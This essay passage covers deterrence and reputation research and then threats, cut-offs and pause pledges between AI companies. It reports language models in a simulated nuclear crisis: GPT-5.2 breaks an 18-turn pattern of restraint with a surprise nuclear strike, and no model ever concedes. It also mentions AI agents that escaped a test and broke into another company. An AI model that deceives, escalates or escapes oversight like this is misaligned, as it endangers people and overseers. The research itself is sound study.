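Saudi Arabia can learn from what happened to Pakistan or Iran only if its leaders think past American conduct is a guide to what the United States will do next. Most of the earlier cases rest on the same assumption. For example, China's intervention in Korea could deter President Johnson only if he thought it showed how China might act in Vietnam. Political scientists have disagreed since the 1990s about whether leaders reason this way. A single case can rarely settle the question, because the leaders involved usually had other reasons for caution. Researchers have therefore compared large numbers of disputes, run surveys and, recently, used language models to simulate crises.

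### Countries that back down

Schelling's view that a retreat in one place would invite challenges elsewhere won wide acceptance before anyone had tested it. Paul Huth and several co-authors ran some of the first statistical tests. According to *Revisiting Reputation*, by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015), Huth's group repeatedly found that a state that had been conciliatory in one crisis fared worse in later dealings with the same opponent.

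However, Huth's group mainly studied great powers protecting other countries, and pairs of long-standing rivals. These countries often quarrel over the same issue again, so past conduct should matter more to them than to most. The group also found that states that had bullied an opponent often suffered for it too. If opponents learned only how resolved a state was, bullying should have helped it. But a humiliated opponent may want to repair its own reputation. Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic found in 2010 that, among long-standing rivals, countries that had backed down were more likely to start another dispute.

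Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied countries in general, using a list of 2,332 military incidents between states from 1816 to 2001. The incidents include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other, and whether the target had recently backed down in a dispute with any country.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted a country as having backed down if it yielded without using force. Its score was 1 the following year and then fell by 0.1 a year to zero. They gave a separate score to countries that had used force and achieved all their aims. They left other outcomes out of both scores because observers could interpret them in more than one way. Egypt, for instance, lost the 1973 war but showed resolve by attacking a stronger opponent.

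| What the country did the year before | Its chance of facing a new challenge, compared with a country that had not done so for ten years |
|---|---|
| Yielded without using force | More than twice as high |
| Yielded, counting only challenges from countries it had not yielded to | About 60 per cent higher |
| Yielded over territory, counting only new disputes over territory | More than 15 times as high |
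| Used force and won | About one third lower |

These figures allow for differences in military strength, distance, alliances and type of government. They also allow for how many disputes each country had recently been in, since a country that frequently quarrels will yield more often and face more challenges whatever its reputation. The last row depends heavily on this adjustment for recent disputes. Without it, the benefit of having won disappears and the harm from having yielded grows. Yielding also made later challenges more likely in comparisons of different years for the same two countries, even after the leader who had backed down left office.

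Something else could still have caused both the retreat and the next challenge. A government that is divided or short of money may back down for that reason, and its rivals may challenge it again because they see the same weakness. The figure for territory needs particular caution because many of the countries that had not yielded probably had no territory in dispute.

Neither score measures failed threats alone. A country that made a threat and then dropped it counts as having yielded, but so does one that gave in to somebody else's threat. The winners include aggressors as well as defenders; the Soviet Union, for example, counts as a winner for crushing the Prague Spring in 1968. A defender that fought hard and ended in a stalemate, as China did in Korea, would count as neither having yielded nor having won. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore provide good evidence that dropping a threat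 invites further challenges, but only indirect evidence that carrying one out prevents them. Peterson's study of sanctions also provided stronger evidence about dropping threats than about carrying them out.

In War on the Rocks, they also cite research showing that governments that make concessions to one separatist group face more challenges than governments that hold firm. An author they had criticised replied in the same publication that the United States does not have to intervene in one country to coerce another. But that author accepted that a state's record probably has some influence on its potential adversaries, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much influence it has.

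### Power and interests instead

Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis rely on a *current calculus*, asking whether the opponent has the power to carry out its threat and enough at stake to want to. If it has both, they will believe the threat even if the opponent has bluffed before, Press said in a remark published by Dartmouth, his university.

Press's *The Credibility of Power* examines how German leaders judged the credibility of Britain and France in the crises of the late 1930s. The two countries had abandoned Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938 and promised the next year to defend Poland. If leaders judge by past conduct, the Germans should have dismissed this promise because of Munich. Press argues that they did not assess British and French credibility that way.

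Press also studied the crises over Berlin from 1958 to 1961 and over Cuba in 1962. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin. He let the deadline pass, set another in 1961 and dropped that one too. Press found that American and British leaders nevertheless took Soviet threats more seriously as the Soviet Union's nuclear forces grew. Russia's warnings over Ukraine may have kept some of their effect for the same reason.

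Most of the defenders in these cases had a record of retreat. Press can therefore show that leaders sometimes believe a country's threats despite its past retreats, but his cases provide much less evidence about a defender that was defied and then fought.

Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) deals with both kinds of record. Mercer drew on psychological research suggesting that people attribute unwelcome behaviour to character and welcome behaviour to circumstances. A challenger welcomes a defender's retreat, so it assumes that circumstances forced the retreat and does not count on another. When the defender stands firm, the challenger is disappointed and attributes the firmness to the defender's character.

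Mercer's theory is fairly encouraging for a defender whose threat has failed, although people often cite him as a sceptic about reputation. A defender who carries out the threat does what the challenger did not want, and may earn a reputation for firmness as a result. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results are consistent with his theory for countries that fought and won, but not for countries that yielded. Mercer also warned that even a victory may not impress an opponent who badly wants to think the winner irresolute. Egypt's leaders fit this description after 1967, since they soon decided that Israel could not stand a long war.

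A challenger that attributes a rival's past action to circumstances rather than character can still learn from it, because the circumstances may recur. An American official could have explained China's entry into the Korean War entirely by the hostile army approaching its border. That official would still have expected China to react the same way to an American army approaching through North Vietnam.

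### Looking before the crisis begins

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think Press was wrong to look for evidence of reputation in what leaders said during crises. When a crisis starts, everyone already knows how the defender behaved in the past, so leaders talk about what is new, such as troop movements and diplomatic messages. Past conduct may also have shaped their view of the defender's interests. A leader who says that Britain cares little about some distant islands may think so because he watched Britain give up other colonies, but he doesn't need to mention those colonies.

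In 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British colony that it claimed. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that since the Suez crisis of 1956 Britain had settled colonial questions by negotiation rather than force, and he took Rhodesia as the latest proof. Argentine officials discussed these precedents before the invasion, but afterwards they only repeated that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them. A researcher who studied only the weeks after the invasion would have found no direct evidence that reputation mattered. The Argentines had also learned the wrong lesson from the precedents, because Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands.

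This is a reasonable reply to Press, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because leaders' references to the past count as evidence for reputation, while the past may have influenced them even if they never mention it. Press accepted that a leader using an adversary's record to judge its interests would be evidence for reputation. Both sides should therefore be willing to settle the question by studying how leaders formed their opinion of an opponent in the months or years before a crisis.

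### Why sincere threats so often fail

The selection effect that Fearon described can make credible threats look less effective than doubtful ones. It works in four steps:

1. Before doing anything, a possible challenger estimates how likely the defender is to fight, using visible signs such as alliances and geography.
2. If a fight looks unlikely, many challengers come forward, including some who only want an easy gain. If a fight looks likely, only the most determined do.
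3. The defender then decides whether to make a threat. Bluffing against a determined challenger is dangerous, so a defender who threatens one usually means it. Against an opportunist, a bluff has a good chance of working.
4. Sincere threats therefore tend to meet determined challengers, who go ahead anyway, while bluffs tend to meet opportunists, who give up.

Suppose three drivers are looking for parking. Parking in a farmer's yard is worth 10 dollars to the first, 30 to the second and 400 to the third, who is late for a wedding. Each would lose 90 dollars if the farmer had the car towed. One farmer is known to be lax, so the drivers put the chance of a tow at 5 per cent, and all three pull in. When the farmer comes out shouting, they raise their estimate to 50 per cent, and the first two leave.

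A second farmer is known to be strict, and the drivers put the chance at 80 per cent from the start. Only the wedding guest pulls in. This farmer shouts too, but the guest already expected that, so she stays.

The lax farmer's shouted warnings worked two times out of three, and the strict farmer's never worked. But counting only shouted warnings leaves out the two of three drivers whom the strict farmer had kept out without shouting. Against any given challenger, a more believable threat is still more likely to work, and Fearon does not claim that credibility makes a threat fail.

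The crisis that led to the First World War shows the pattern, because the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, responded most to the warning he least expected. Austria's leaders expected Serbia to fight rather than accept their ultimatum, so Serbia's mobilisation made no difference, though it was sincere. Bethmann thought Russia about as likely as not to fight, and Russian mobilisation did not stop Germany either. He thought Britain was less likely to join in. When the British foreign secretary indicated on 29 July 1914 that Britain might not stay out, Bethmann twice cabled Vienna to urge restraint, but by then it was too late.

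Fearon contrasts this with a dispute of 1902–03, in which Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts. Washington had indicated that it would not object as long as nobody took any territory. President Theodore Roosevelt then gathered a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany agreed to arbitration. Roosevelt probably would not have gone to war, but Germany had not been seeking a conflict with the United States.

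Fearon thinks these cases support his theory but don't settle the question, because nobody knows what an earlier British warning would have done. He also checked Huth's data. Defenders were more likely to fight for an ally or a nearby country, yet their threats failed more often in those crises, as he had predicted. Trade did not fit the theory, because defenders were more likely to fight for a close trading partner and their threats on its behalf also succeeded more often.

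### What a failed threat reveals

If Fearon is right, a threat that failed is more likely to have been sincere than one that worked. A rival that sees several of a defender's threats fail should therefore ask whether the defender carried them out, rather than conclude from the failures that it bluffs.

A challenger may learn very little even from a sincere threat. Fearon notes that a challenger who expected firmness has already taken it into account, so the threat has no added effect. Such a challenger also learns little if the defender goes on to fight, as in the early towns of the chain-store model. The wedding guest learns nothing about the strict farmer when he has her car towed, though an onlooker who knew less about him might. A challenger learns more from a fight if it had doubted the defender, as Washington doubted China in 1950.

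Selection affects Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's study less than it affects studies of crises alone, because they included pairs of countries that had no dispute in a given year. Some selection remains because a country could earn a reputation in their data only by getting into a dispute.

### How people judge resolve

*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, by Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo, reports a survey experiment in which Americans judged countries in imaginary disputes. The researchers varied each country's features at random, so they could separate the effect of its past actions from the effects of its other features. Respondents paid attention to military strength and the stakes, as Press would expect, but also to signals and past actions. They judged democracies less resolute than autocracies, although one might expect audience costs to make democratic threats more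 believable.

The experiment shows that people use a country's past conduct when they are told about it, even if they also know about power and interests, but it cannot show how often leaders do so. Respondents read the country's record in a short list of facts, but a leader has to remember it or hear about it from an adviser, who may have reasons for choosing one precedent over another.

*Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports growing agreement among scholars that reputations exist and attach to leaders as well as states. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) argue that a reputation is more likely to belong to the leader when that leader has unusual influence over the policy, though they find that some reputations outlast a change of government. A failed threat may therefore do less to deter later moves once the leader who carried it out leaves office.

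### Strong defenders and their promises

To be deterred, a challenger has to believe both the threat and the assurance that it will be spared if it holds back. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that a defender's power makes the second belief harder to hold. A strong defender can easily carry out its threat, but it can just as easily make a new demand after the challenger gives way.

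They tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus. It threatened to act if Washington refused, and experts explained that this meant provocations against American forces in the East China Sea. China was therefore the defender, although its threat was compellent.

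Some respondents read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others that the United States was. Some read that China had kept a territorial agreement with Vietnam for five years, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated China's threat and its promise on five-point scales.

| What respondents read about China | Belief in its threat | Belief in its promise |
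|---|---|---|
| It was the stronger power | Rose by 0.40 | Fell by 0.18 |
| It had kept its agreement with Vietnam | No clear change | Rose by 0.34 |

Respondents were about 13 per cent less willing to resist China's demand if China had kept its agreement with Vietnam. A defender may therefore gain by showing restraint as well as strength, and in this experiment restraint did not make its threat less believable. Respondents also learned from how China had treated another country, and a threat can deter third parties later only if they learn in this way.

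The survey supports the claim that a strong defender is harder to trust, but it did not vary whether China had carried out earlier threats, so it provides no evidence that a record of carrying them out has the same effect. Other research gives reason to suspect that it might. The political scientist Max Abrahms argues that terrorists who use extreme violence make their threats more believable and their promises less so. Beardsley and colleagues, who studied 300 international crises between 1963 and 2019, describe a similar dilemma for governments. A state that turns quickly to violence may convince its opponent that it will fight, but also that it would be a poor partner in any settlement.

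One study found that opponents tended to answer escalation with escalation when little was at stake, and that crises were more likely to stay peaceful when a visibly strong challenger acted without violence. The study covers moves within one crisis, so it does not rule out that a reputation for fighting helps in the next. But a defender that fights over a small matter to build its reputation risks enlarging the current dispute.

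In the Korean War, American strength undermined American promises. According to the political scientist Thomas Christensen, Mao became convinced that war with the United States was inevitable when American forces crossed the 38th parallel in October 1950, and he dismissed later American promises of restraint. Saddam Hussein had a similar reason not to comply with American demands in 2002 and 2003, because Washington would not promise to leave him in power if he did. Both men expected a large loss from holding back (*h* in the earlier formula), and a more convincing threat would not have reduced it.

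Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, received assurances before he gave up his nuclear programme in 2003. Eight years later the United States joined a military intervention against his government. A leader considering a similar bargain now has to decide whether such assurances will last, even if he is sure that Washington carries out its threats.

### A tournament of language models

Historians cannot rerun a crisis, but researchers can simulate many with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time and had a record of the opponent's earlier conduct, in which older moves gradually faded.

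Nuclear threats seldom made the other side retreat. Payne could observe what followed 268 nuclear-level actions, from alerts to strikes, and the opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of them. The figure fell to 18 per cent for actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear strikes. Payne reports that the few successes went to players that had already followed through on their threats, not to those that only announced them or had large arsenals.

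That is what we would expect if carrying out a threat helps the next one succeed, but the number of cases is small. Players that follow through may also be more aggressive or better placed in other ways. We cannot tell from the 25 per cent figure whether nuclear threats made opponents more or less cautious without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after conventional attacks.

The players used past conduct to predict future conduct, sometimes disastrously. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and kept its word. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four of its games against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the basis of that record. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 instead ordered a large nuclear attack,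 which the simulation's rule for random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's conduct in earlier turns was a poor guide to its last move because the deadline had made holding back equivalent to losing.

Payne also concludes that conflict accelerated when both players found each other's word credible, but the evidence is thin. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which rated each other highly, reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as highly but played for the full 40 turns, while two copies of Gemini, which distrusted each other, reached the nuclear level on turn 1. Each pair played only one such game.

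One important difference between states and these players is that real governments do yield, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's study depends on cases in which they did. The models had eight options for making concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and never chose any of them. The mildest thing any player did was return to its starting position, in about 7 per cent of its choices. Payne also cites Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

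The tournament's percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate how often governments would back down. Simulations are more useful for checking whether an argument about reputation is consistent and for suggesting patterns to look for in historical records. A researcher could, for example, simulate the same crisis hundreds of times, changing only whether the defender had carried out its last failed threat. Payne's tournament did not test that difference on its own. Even a clear result would show only how the models respond, so researchers would still need to look for the same pattern in the decisions of real governments.

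## Warnings and commitments between AI companies

Companies that build the most advanced AI models also threaten one another, but have done so for only a few years. They compete for the same customers and sometimes buy each other's services, and several of their leaders say the industry is moving too fast. A developer that wants a rival to slow down, keep its safeguards or stop copying its models can threaten the rival, offer to restrain itself, or warn that the technology is dangerous. Here, the developer making the threat is the defender and the rival is the challenger.

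| What the developer says | What it costs the developer | Can rivals see it carried out? | What rivals may learn if it fails once |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If you go ahead, we will match you" | It takes on the danger it objected to | Yes for a public release, no for internal work | That going ahead brings only a short lead, or that standards fall easily |
| "We will cut off your access" | Lost sales | Yes, almost at once | That the developer means it, and how much the loss hurts |
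| "We will publish, sue or ask for regulation" | Legal fees, awkward questions in court, rules that bind it too | Yes | How courts and governments respond |
| "We will hold back if you do" | Lost ground if the rival keeps going | Only if somebody can inspect its work | Whether a deal is possible at all |
| "This is dangerous" | Little, unless it also slows down | There is nothing to carry out | Whether the developer exaggerates |

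A developer that offers to slow down only if its rival does is also threatening to keep racing otherwise. A warning that only describes a danger makes no threat, so rivals who ignore it are not defying one. But if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, they will remember the warning, much as governments in Sartori's account remember a bluff.

### Cutting off a rival's access

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the coding tool Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to them. The press had reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said at a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through a month later, but the press attributed this to a disagreement between OpenAI and Microsoft over rights to Windsurf's technology,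 so the failed purchase is poor evidence that the cut-off worked. Another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

That summer Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. Anthropic's terms forbade customers to use Claude to build competing products, and it told Wired that OpenAI's engineers had broken them. If Anthropic's account is right, this was a failed threat, since the terms had warned OpenAI in advance. OpenAI replied that testing rival models was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, so other companies could tell which uses it would tolerate.

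The largest of these disputes began on 14 August 2026, when Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the final day and said Cursor would get no new models before then.

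OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives two reasons for distrusting the new owner. It says that after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that his AI company, xAI, had broken OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that xAI had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's, a practice called *distillation*. OpenAI's terms had failed to stop xAI, and OpenAI responded by withdrawing its models from Cursor, a different business with the same owner. Other companies that Musk controls, or might buy, now have reason to expect similar treatment.

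The loss to Cursor looks small, however. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of its traffic. Developers could still use those models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". He had reason to say this whether or not it was true, but the figures support him. In the earlier formula, OpenAI had raised *p*, the chance of punishment, but had also shown that *c*, the loss from it, was low.

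Anthropic refused to supply one coding tool because a rival might buy it. But a year later, it offered to supply more to another tool that a rival had already bought. A company that loses one supplier can therefore often turn to another, as Iran could until Europe joined the American sanctions.

Cut-offs might deter further distillation and further purchases of companies that depend on a rival's models. None of these three episodes provides good evidence that this happened, such as an email in which a buyer gave up a purchase because a supplier might withdraw, or a laboratory that stopped distilling after it saw another punished. OpenAI also described its decision on Cursor as a precaution, and it may have been content to keep its new models away from SpaceX whether or not this deterred anyone else.

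### Lawsuits, accusations and regulation

Musk sued in 2024 to stop OpenAI from changing from a nonprofit into a commercial company. OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm in October 2025, before the case came to trial, and in May 2026 a jury ruled against him. Engadget reports that Musk made his admission about distillation under cross-examination in this case, so his lawsuit gave OpenAI one of its reasons for leaving Cursor. A similar lawsuit is now less of a threat to other AI companies that want to reorganise, and a greater risk for any founder who brings one.

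Public accusations are easier to make but deter less. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models, but a company outside the reach of American courts may lose little from being named.

A developer that asks for regulation would have to obey the rules itself, which makes the request harder to fake. But a large company can usually afford to comply more easily than a small one, and some critics of the calls for government action in 2026 said that such action would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. A small rival may therefore take a sincere request for safety rules as an attempt to shut it out.

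### Why a rival's warning looks self-serving

Warnings of danger raise the same suspicion. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting risks. Each has to decide whether to start an expensive safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A laboratory that frightens its rival into starting such a project gains an advantage even if there is no danger, and the rival knows this.

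Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the next generation of models will be dangerous. Its rival would always warn of a real danger, but would also warn half the time when there was none. A warning therefore raises the laboratory's estimate only from 10 to 18 per cent. If the laboratory can check the evidence well enough to catch nine out of ten false alarms, a warning that survives the check raises its estimate to 69 per cent.

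The model similarly implies that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. This is difficult to arrange, because the details a rival needs to repeat a test may also help it copy the system. If a developer instead shows only its most alarming results, as it may be tempted to do, the model predicts that rivals will distrust the evidence it shares.

The model also contains a *hysteresis trap*, in which both laboratories set their risk threshold for acting so high that they never act, because each fears losing its place in the race. A laboratory in this trap may go on even if it fully believes its rival's warning.

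A developer can make its warning more credible by slowing its own work. OpenAI slowed the development of Astra, its most advanced model at the time, after its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company, Hugging Face. The delay postponed sales, which a company would be reluctant to do just to mislead its rivals. But rivals could attribute the delay to fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, and conclude that the danger came from flaws in OpenAI's own precautions.

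*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a public accident, or "warning shot", would change little by itself, although some people expect one to persuade everyone at once. Companies might come to expect a worse disaster, but if the runner-up gets almost nothing, each still has to hurry. A company that thinks it is better placed than its rival might even speed up. In the paper's model, an accident slows the race only if it leads to something that changes what the companies stand to gain or lose, such as legal liability or an arrangement to share the winner's profits.

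### Threatening to match a rival

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need. Under the clause, OpenAI might lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

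OpenAI presented this as a rule for its own conduct, but it could also deter competitors. Suppose a company gains 10 by skipping safeguards that everyone else keeps, and loses 5 if others skip them too. It should keep its safeguards if it thinks others are more than two-thirds likely to follow. However, OpenAI said only that it might follow, slowly and part of the way. These conditions reassure the public but weaken any threat to a competitor.

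If a rival ignored the clause and OpenAI did lower its requirements, the next developer would learn that it could expect a shorter lead from skipping safeguards but also less criticism, because two large companies had already relaxed theirs. Carrying out the threat could therefore encourage the conduct it was meant to prevent.

### Promises to pause

By 2024 several developers had published promises that depended mainly on what their own models could do. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment calls them *if-then commitments*: if a model can do something dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, then certain safeguards must be in place. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to stop development in some circumstances if the safeguards were not in place. Google DeepMind said it would pause or take additional precautions, which gave it more discretion.

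A promise that applies whatever a rival does gives the rival little reason to hold back. If anything, the rival gains when its more cautious competitor stops. Anthropic partly allowed for this in its October 2024 policy, stating in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if another leading developer went ahead without equivalent ones. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

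Anthropic changed the rule openly, which probably did less harm to its reputation for honesty than breaking it secretly would have. But other companies could no longer count on Anthropic to stop, and anyone who makes a similar pledge now has to explain why it will last. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) had warned that trust between AI companies can move in cycles. A company that shows less trust in another should expect less in return, though showing more trust can also bring more in return.

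A month before the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that such a deal was very hard to make enforceable.

### When stopping depends on the other side

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies whose profits rise as their own technology advances and fall as their rival's does. Pushing the leading technology further risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits, and a company that stops development cannot start again. Beyond a certain point, each company would like to stop if the other does.

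If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by that point at the latest. If the news arrives late, the first company to stop falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster is certain, even though both would have preferred to stop.

Each company may also suspect that the other will never stop racing. Fudenberg and Koh took this idea from Kreps and Wilson, who showed that a small chance that the chain is tough keeps entrants out in the chain-store game. Between AI companies, the doubt is harmful because a large enough chance that the rival will never stop keeps both racing.

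The amount of trust companies need can be calculated from one of the paper's numerical examples. If the unit of time is a year, a race in this example leads to disaster after one year on average. If news of a stop takes two years on average to reach the rival, both companies race to disaster when each puts the chance that the other is willing to stop below about 9 per cent. When they put it above about 17 per cent, a company does better by stopping first. Between these thresholds, they may either stop together or never stop. The thresholds are low because the danger is extreme, and companies that thought it smaller would need more trust.

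Faster news does not always help. If news takes 15 months to arrive instead of two years, the thresholds move to about 11 and 13 per cent. Stopping first becomes safer because a willing rival follows sooner, but a company also loses less by waiting to see whether the other has stopped. As a result, two companies with 10 per cent trust in each other, which might have stopped together before, will now race.

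A failed offer can therefore do lasting damage. If a company says it will stop when its rival does, and the rival promises to stop but carries on, the company has reason to think the rival is the kind that never stops. Its trust may fall too low for stopping to make sense, and a later offer from the same rival would have to overcome that distrust.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models companies that can slow down and speed up again, so a company that goes too fast can expect its rival to race in response. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading AI model is ahead of that research. Two evenly matched companies can then *pace* themselves by advancing no faster than safety research does.

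Pacing has to be worth more to the companies than racing. In the model, it is when the disaster rate from racing is above (1 − s)m, where s is the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed and m is the rate at which profits grow when both race. If profits grow by 25 per cent a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, pacing is worth more once the yearly chance of disaster from racing exceeds roughly 12 per cent.

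The threat to race is useful only in a middle range of danger. When the danger is low, companies race despite the threat. When it is very high, a company would no longer benefit from racing in response, so its rival would not believe the threat, but both would rather pace themselves anyway. In the middle range, racing and pacing are both stable outcomes, and faster safety research does not remove the racing outcome, even when it moves almost as fast as development. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a related conclusion about two countries. Cooperation becomes more stable when they think the downsides of rushing outweigh the benefit of being first, but they may still rush.

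Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies often use a model internally before they release it, and the longer they can hide it, the larger the lead they can build before anyone responds.

In September 2026, Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across companies, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported the call and said his company would match that commitment.

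Evaluators who can see unreleased models would help rivals learn sooner that a company has pulled ahead. They might also be able to check a warning that competitors would otherwise dismiss. But the pledge required little of Altman when he made it, and he did not promise to slow down. How much it reveals about OpenAI depends on what the evaluators can see and whom they can tell. The pledge is also weak evidence that threats work, because Anthropic had not threatened to do anything if OpenAI refused.

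### A pact that depends on the laggard

Competing AI companies are rarely equally advanced, and the leader may see no need for a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows how a trailing competitor's ability to resume the race can deter the leader from breaking an agreement. The paper models two states seeking a breakthrough that would give the first to reach it a large and lasting benefit and impose a cost on the other. The states' research can also cause accidents that hurt both. Similar reasoning could apply to companies.

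Under the pact, the laggard gives up its own research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader can expect to make the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for it. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the pact ends and they race.

When the technology is valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing, whether the pact works can depend on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. With a gap of three or more, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it would stop sharing. Reducing the harm from losing from 4 to 1 did not help, because although the laggard was then willing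 to give up at any distance, the leader no longer cared enough to share.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology works. The laggard falls further behind each year, until the leader could stop paying without starting a race. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing just before it happens. The leader foresees that too and plans to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning carries back to the first payment, as in Selten's paradox, so they never make the deal. Sharing technology avoids this because it keeps the laggard strong enough to threaten a race.

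The pact can sometimes survive poor monitoring. If the breakthrough is far off, or accidents are likely, a laggard may gain too little from secret research to try it. If the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can share discoveries on a fixed schedule. But a leader that has had a run of bad luck may have nothing new to share, and the pact then collapses even though nobody cheated.

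Stafford and Trager compare their pact to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that some studies found countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. An AI company that shared its discoveries would similarly be helping a competitor that might later abandon the pact.

Most AI companies sell access to their models without explaining how the models work, which is more like payment than sharing. A company that relies on a rival's model and stops building its own gradually loses the ability to compete again. Losing access would then hurt it more, and it would have less to threaten in return, so the supplier would have less reason to keep its promises.

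The threat in this pact can deter only the first violation, because after that the two sides race permanently and have no threat left. A short race followed by another chance to cooperate might preserve some deterrence, but only if the loser believed that the winner intended to return to the deal.

### One developer and three rivals

Suppose a developer threatens to punish any of three rivals that drops its safeguards, and the three decide one after another. In the chain-store model with b = 0.5, the first rival keeps its safeguards if it thinks there is more than a one in eight chance that the developer is tough. With so few rivals, the developer has few later decisions to influence by punishing one now, so it needs a good reputation for toughness from the start.

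However, new models appear several times a year, so each rival gets many chances. Three rivals and four releases a year make twelve decisions, which lowers the threshold to about one in 4,000. But the same three companies decide each time, and each may keep defying the developer to look determined, as in Kreps and Wilson's war of attrition. They may also treat the next release as the last if they expect one company to gain a decisive advantage soon, and a reputation would then be worth little.

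The thresholds also assume that punishment turns the rival's gain into a loss. Losing the models that handle 5 per cent of its traffic would hardly outweigh the gain for Cursor, whose new owner had just paid 60 billion dollars for it. A rival that still gains after being cut off will go ahead even if it is certain of the punishment, so the developer's reputation makes no difference.

In the model, everyone can see which towns a rival has entered, but an AI developer may not learn for months that a competitor has trained a dangerous AI system or dropped a safety test. The developer may then punish the wrong company, or punish so late that onlookers do not connect the penalty with the offence.

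Competition law limits what AI companies can do together. A company can usually decide alone to stop supplying a customer or to delay its own model. But American and European law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint promise to slow down could fall under that ban. Developers that agreed to cut off the same rival could also be accused of organising a boycott. Unless governments grant an exemption or set the limits themselves, companies are therefore freest to cut off a customer separately, which is the kind of cut-off the customer can most easily evade.

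Carrying out a threat to race has a further defect: unlike a price war, it punishes the rivals that held back along with the one that didn't. When the chain fights in one town, firms in the other towns lose nothing. But if one of three rivals drops its safeguards and the developer responds by dropping its own, the other two face a greater danger and also fall behind. This breaks the assurance that restraint would spare them and raises *h*, the loss they expect from holding back, so they have more reason to race as well.

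## Threats to sabotage a rival state's AI project

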